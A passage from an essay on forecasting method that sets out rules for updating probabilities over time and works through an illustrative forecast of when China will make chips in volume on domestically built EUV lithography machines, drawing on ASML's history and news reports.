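| 2031 | 23% | 34% | 40% |
| 2036 | 25% | 26% | 39% |
| 2041 | 28% | 17% | 37% |
| 2046 | 31% | 8% | 36% |

Leaving the 2050 forecast at 41% for twenty years ignores the time that has passed, but lowering the last column as fast as the one before it treats a missed date as proof of a hard limit. Davidson's forecast for AGI by 2036 similarly falls from 8.0% to 4.6% if AGI has not arrived by 2025. These figures account only for the passage of time, and news about the work itself can matter far more.

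A practical schedule could look like this:

1. **At the start**, write down probabilities for several dates, such as 2030, 2040 and 2050, along with the annual chance and the probability of a hard limit behind them. List the events that would change the forecast and say by how much.
2. **Once a year**, allow for the year that has passed and check the component measures, spending and staffing. In the last two years before a deadline, do this every three months.
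3. **When a listed event happens**, change the forecast at once. Suppose Varenia has a 25% chance of a certified engine by 2040, and the forecaster wrote that a full-power run on Varenian blades before 2032 would be four times as likely if the engine was going to succeed. If that run takes place, the odds go from 1 to 3 to 4 to 3, or 57%.
4. **When a deadline passes**, score every forecast for that date, including the ones that now look silly. If the event happens early, record the result but wait for the deadline before adding it to the average, so that early successes don't distort the score.

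Writing down in advance how much a given result would change a forecast makes it harder to explain bad news away. It also protects against overreacting to a dramatic headline. If Varenia's engine runs for twelve minutes instead of nine and then breaks the same blade, a forecaster who expected that result whether or not Varenia eventually succeeds has no reason to change the probability.

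## A worked forecast: Chinese machines for making the most advanced chips

When will China produce chips in commercial volume on Chinese-built extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines? People close to the subject give dates more than ten years apart, partly because they mean different milestones. The question is still open, so it is a good one for trying the steps in order.

### The machine and its only seller

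EUV machines are the most advanced kind of lithography machine, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. They make their light by firing lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, which heats the tin to about 200,000 degrees Celsius. Glass absorbs this light, so they focus it with mirrors that take months to make. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that the largest models weigh 180 tons and puts the price at around $250 million. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) counts over 100,000 components in each machine and 5,100 suppliers. ASML has also restricted access to the parts that are hardest to copy. It bought the maker of its light source, owns 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the mirrors, and forbids core suppliers to sell EUV parts to anyone else.

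ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China, because the United States persuaded the Dutch government to block the exports. But Chinese chipmakers own many of ASML's older immersion machines, which shine deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through water. They can make "7-nanometer" chips with these machines by exposing the same layer of the chip several times. The term "7-nanometer" refers to a generation of chips rather than a physical measurement.

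### What people said China could not do

ASML's leaders have mostly avoided saying "never". In January 2023 Peter Wennink, then chief executive, said of China's engineers that "ultimately they will get there" and "the laws of physics in China are the same as here", according to Data Center Knowledge's *U.S. Sanctions Push China to Create Own Chip Tech*.

A month earlier, Wennink had been less careful. He said that artificial intelligence needs the most advanced chips, and that "they are made with EUV and are therefore not produced in China" (Slashdot, *Dutch Chip Equipment Maker ASML's CEO Pushes Back Against US Export Rules*). In August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometer processor that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had made with immersion machines. SMIC has since made AI chips for Huawei the same way. Wennink was right that China had no EUV machine, but he treated the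 lack of one method as proof that China could not make advanced chips, even though the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had been making 7-nanometer chips on immersion machines since 2018.

After the phone appeared, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told a House committee that she had no evidence China could make such chips at scale. This narrower claim has held up better than Wennink's. American Affairs describes SMIC's yields (the share of chips that work) as low and inconsistent, and HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* calls repeated exposure far more expensive than EUV.

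Wennink's successor, Christophe Fouquet, said in 2024 that without EUV China "will lag 10 to 15 years behind the West", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*. He gave the same figure in November 2026, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远！ASML CEO富凯：还要追赶10至15年* (2026). His estimate had not shrunk as time passed, much as Americans kept saying that the Soviet bomb was "five years" away.

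It can also mean two things. The first commercial chips made with EUV appeared in 2019, so a country 10 to 15 years behind would produce its own between 2029 and 2034. But according to the Chinese headline, China needs 10 to 15 more years to catch up, which gives 2036 to 2041.

In April 2025 Fouquet said China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology. A Chinese prototype was already running in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen, Reuters reported that December. Former ASML engineers had built it, partly with components salvaged from older ASML machines. It filled nearly an entire factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not made working chips. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

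The prototype surprised many analysts, but it did not refute Fouquet, who had given no date and no milestone.

### Three milestones

Other forecasters have also had trouble with wording. Low and colleagues point out that one public forecasting question is about a "fully functional" EUV machine, a description that a single prototype might meet many years before volume production. They also cite the analyst Dylan Patel, who predicted "pre-commercial" Chinese EUV machines by 2030. ASML had machines that fit this description from 2006 to 2019.

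These criteria are tighter:

| Milestone | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Working prototype | An EUV machine assembled in China prints a circuit pattern, with lines no wider than 20 nanometers, over a full chip-sized area of a wafer |
| First saleable chip | A product on open sale contains a chip that a Chinese company made with at least one exposure on such a machine |
| Volume production | Chinese companies use such machines to make at least 10,000 finished wafers a month for six months in a row |

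The Shenzhen machine would already pass a test that required only EUV light. A test that required it to print any pattern at all would still be too easy. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes Ahn Jin-ho, a South Korean EUV specialist, as saying that a company in his country could claim to have developed a light source and printed a pattern, though this means little for commercial chipmaking.

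These criteria allow foreign staff, stolen designs and imported chemicals, but exclude any machine whose light source or main mirrors came out of an ASML EUV machine. The exclusion matters because chips from a smuggled machine would not show that China could build its own. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine* recounts American claims that China has obtained an ASML EUV machine, which ASML disputes. ASML's records show 314 EUV machines in operation and 26 retired, none of them in mainland China, according to 凤凰网's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026).

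Taking a chip apart will not show whether the second milestone has been met, because repeated exposure on an immersion machine can also produce very fine lines. A judge would need evidence from inside the factory, such as a company statement confirmed by two independent news organizations. Because the program is secret, waiting two years after each deadline before scoring would be sensible.

The third milestone would need several good machines. Suppose each wafer needs 12 EUV exposures, and a machine completes 50 exposures an hour for 500 hours a month. That machine can process about 2,100 wafers a month, so processing 10,000 a month would take five.

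### ASML's own history as the reference class

Only ASML has brought EUV to market, so Low and colleagues, who made their forecast with the AI Futures Project, use ASML's history in two ways. First, they take the 23 years the whole industry needed, from the founding of an EUV research consortium in 1997 to TSMC's production of 5-nanometer chips with EUV in 2020, and add them to the start of China's effort. Second, they match China's prototype to an old ASML machine and add the time ASML needed from there.

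The first four rows of this table are theirs. The fifth follows from a comparison by the bank UBS, and the last from the date Reuters gives for ASML's first working prototype. These two rows count to 2019, when the first commercial EUV chips appeared, instead of to 2020.

| Starting point in China | Western equivalent | Years needed from there | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | ASML demonstration machine, 2008 | 12 | 2037 |
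| Prototype, 2025 | ASML demonstration machine, 2006 | 14 | 2039 |
| National industrial plan, 2015 | Research consortium, 1997 | 23 | 2038 |
| Huawei takes a central role, 2021 | Research consortium, 1997 | 23 | 2044 |
| State of the industry, 2026 | ASML in 2004 | 15 | 2041 |
| Prototype, 2025 | ASML's first working prototype, 2001 | 18 | 2043 |

Low and colleagues conclude that forecasts of commercial EUV production should start from the late 2030s. The same methods give dates from 2032 to 2038, centered around 2035, for immersion machines good enough to make 7-nanometer chips.

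UBS analyst Francois-Xavier Bouvignies wrote that the Chinese "seem to be at a similar stage to ASML in 2004", according to Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*. The comparison is reasonable, since ASML shipped its first immersion machine that year and already had an early EUV prototype. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that UBS thinks China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within the next decade. Frank Rohmund, who runs the Zeiss division that makes ASML's mirrors, called 15 years a reasonable estimate, which also points to 2041, but he added that China's progress was hard to gauge (권, 2026, *자이스 "中 EUV, ASML 따라잡는 데 15년…수출규제는 역효과*).

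ASML and Zeiss have an interest in these estimates because both oppose tighter controls on immersion machines, and a long Chinese lag makes it easier to argue that the present controls are enough. That is a reason to treat their estimates with some caution, but not to ignore them, because their dates agree with those of UBS.

A larger problem is that every date in the table assumes China will move exactly as fast as ASML and its partners did. The range from 2037 to 2044 reflects only uncertainty about where to start counting. A reader of the forecast on the AI Futures Project site objected that, with only one case to go on, the answer could even be "never".

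The one case, ASML, was also selected because it succeeded. Nikon and Canon worked on EUV too, but neither brought a machine to market, so a reference class of companies that tried would have one success in three. That rate is less discouraging for China than it seems, because Nikon and Canon needed a product that would pay for itself, while the Chinese government may be willing to lose money for decades.

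A forecast for China should use ASML's timetable as its central estimate and allow for both faster and slower progress. Treating that timetable as the fastest possible pace would repeat the CIA's mistake about the Soviet bomb.

### Reasons for an earlier or later date

Low and colleagues give several reasons why China could be faster than ASML. Chinese engineers know which approach works, whereas ASML tried liquid xenon as its light source before turning to tin. Chinese companies can hire people who have done the work before, and they can study parts from old machines while Chinese suppliers learn to make their own. Hackers have repeatedly broken into ASML. Money is also less of an obstacle, since a state fund plans to invest $48 billion in chips and has named lithography as a target.

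Better AI could speed up simulation, software development and the choice of experiments, and Low and colleagues call the size of this effect a large source of uncertainty. If their colleagues at the AI Futures Project are right to expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027, the pace of ASML's human engineers may be a poor guide to progress in the 2030s, although the physical work of polishing mirrors and running wafers would remain.

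The reasons for a later date mainly concern suppliers and customers. Zeiss was a world leader in optics before EUV began, and China has no equivalent. Chinese firms supply less than 1% of the light-sensitive chemicals that even the older DUV machines need. ASML also improved its machines over many years with TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which tested them on real wafers. Chinese chipmakers have less experience and have avoided domestic machines when they could get ASML's. One Chinese executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine".

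That reluctance may matter less now. Since the end of 2025, China has required chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

Knowing the route ASML took and hiring its former staff mostly help China build a prototype. Weak suppliers and inexperienced customers do the most harm later, when the machine has to run day and night with few faults. China could therefore get a prototype working sooner than ASML's history suggests and still take longer than ASML to reach volume production.

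### The components in autumn 2026

| Measure | China | Commercial standard |
|---|---|---|
| Power of the light source shown in Shanghai | over 15 watts | about 600 watts |
| Power of a university group's source in Harbin | about 100 watts | about 600 watts |
| Share of laser energy turned into EUV light, best Chinese solid-state laser design | 3.42% | about 5.5% |
| Mirrors | no published figure | Zeiss mirrors |
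| Immersion machines built in a year | about 5 in 2026 | about 130 at ASML |

In October 2026 the startup Langdao Silex showed the Shanghai light source, with a claimed 90% of its components made in China. News reports said it was three to five years from commercial use, or 2029 to 2031. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* traces the estimate to staff at the exhibition, who were talking about mass production of the light source alone. The company's page describes the model as a low-power source that can run for more than 100 hours. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* cautions that an EUV machine needs more than a light source.

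The estimate looks optimistic even for the light source if it has to meet the needs of a chip factory, which would require 40 times as much power. ASML and its supplier went from roughly 10 watts in 2011 to 250 in 2017, a 25-fold gain in six years. At the same rate, Langdao would need about seven years and reach that level in 2033. Knowing how ASML did it could make Langdao faster, and the Harbin group already produces more power. The light source therefore probably won't delay China the longest.

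The mirrors are a better candidate. Reuters' sources said the Shenzhen prototype performed poorly largely because it lacked optics like Zeiss's, and that its optics still needed significant refinement. As with Varenia's turbine blades, the figure a forecaster most needs is missing.

Immersion machines show how well Chinese companies can build lithography equipment in quantity. Potkin reports in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* that a state-owned company, Aishengna, began producing them in July 2026, with about five planned for that year and 20 for 2027. The machines still need testing, and JP Morgan analysts cautioned that making a handful is not the same as making machines reliable enough for volume manufacturing. Tom's Hardware adds that many critical parts come from Japan and that late deliveries have limited output.

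UBS expects China to mass-produce immersion machines within two to five years. Low and colleagues forecast 2035 for a milestone that also requires chipmakers to use the machines for 7-nanometer chips on a large scale. The news from Aishengna is modestly encouraging for China and fits both forecasts.

### An illustrative forecast

The probabilities below illustrate the method. They are rounded judgments, and another careful forecaster could differ by 10 or 15 percentage points in the middle rows.

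| By the end of | Working prototype | First saleable chip | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 60% | 8% | 2% |
| 2035 | 88% | 40% | 20% |
| 2040 | 95% | 68% | 50% |
| 2050 | 97% | 90% | 85% |

ASML already makes these machines, so no hard limit prevents China from building them, and the Chinese government is clearly making a serious attempt. The forecast for volume production therefore depends almost entirely on how fast China progresses.

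To reach volume production by 2030, China would have to get there within five years of its 2025 prototype. ASML took 12 to 14 years from a comparable machine. People inside the Chinese project hope only for working chips by 2030. The remaining 2% allows for a more advanced project that outsiders have not heard about.

**2035.** Ten years would be 17 to 29% less time than ASML took. As a check, suppose there is a 70% chance that a good enough light source is ready in time, a 50% chance that good enough mirrors are ready too if so, and a 55% chance that chipmakers can then run the machines reliably in volume. Multiplying these gives a 19% chance that all three happen.

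A date of **2040** allows fifteen years, slightly longer than ASML took. Of the six dates in the earlier table, three fall before 2040 and three after.

**2050.** Twenty-five years leaves time for long delays. Most of the remaining 15% covers cases where China stops needing its own EUV machines, because the Dutch government allows exports again or another technology replaces EUV. It also covers war and machines that never become reliable enough.

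The next table shows how some possible events would change the 20% forecast for 2035. The middle column gives the probability of each event if volume production arrives by 2035, divided by its probability if it doesn't.

| Event | Times as likely | New figure for 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese EUV machine prints the pattern described above by the end of 2028 | 2 | 33% |
| A Chinese chipmaker sells chips made on at least 20 domestic immersion machines by the end of 2028 | 2 | 33% |
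| A Chinese light source runs at 250 watts for a month by the end of 2029 | 3 | 43% |
| The Dutch government allows EUV exports to China again | 0.5 | 11% |
| No Chinese EUV machine has printed the pattern by the end of 2030 | 0.2 | 5% |

The first three events would partly reflect the same progress, so a forecaster who saw all of them should not apply each multiplier in full.

The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, is harder to place in the table. It would ban selling immersion machines to China's leading chipmakers and servicing the ones they already own. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said this would speed up China's development of competing machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). But it could also slow that development by idling some of the factories where Chinese engineers would test the machines. If the bill passes, a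 forecaster could leave the figure at 20% until orders for domestic machines show which effect is larger.
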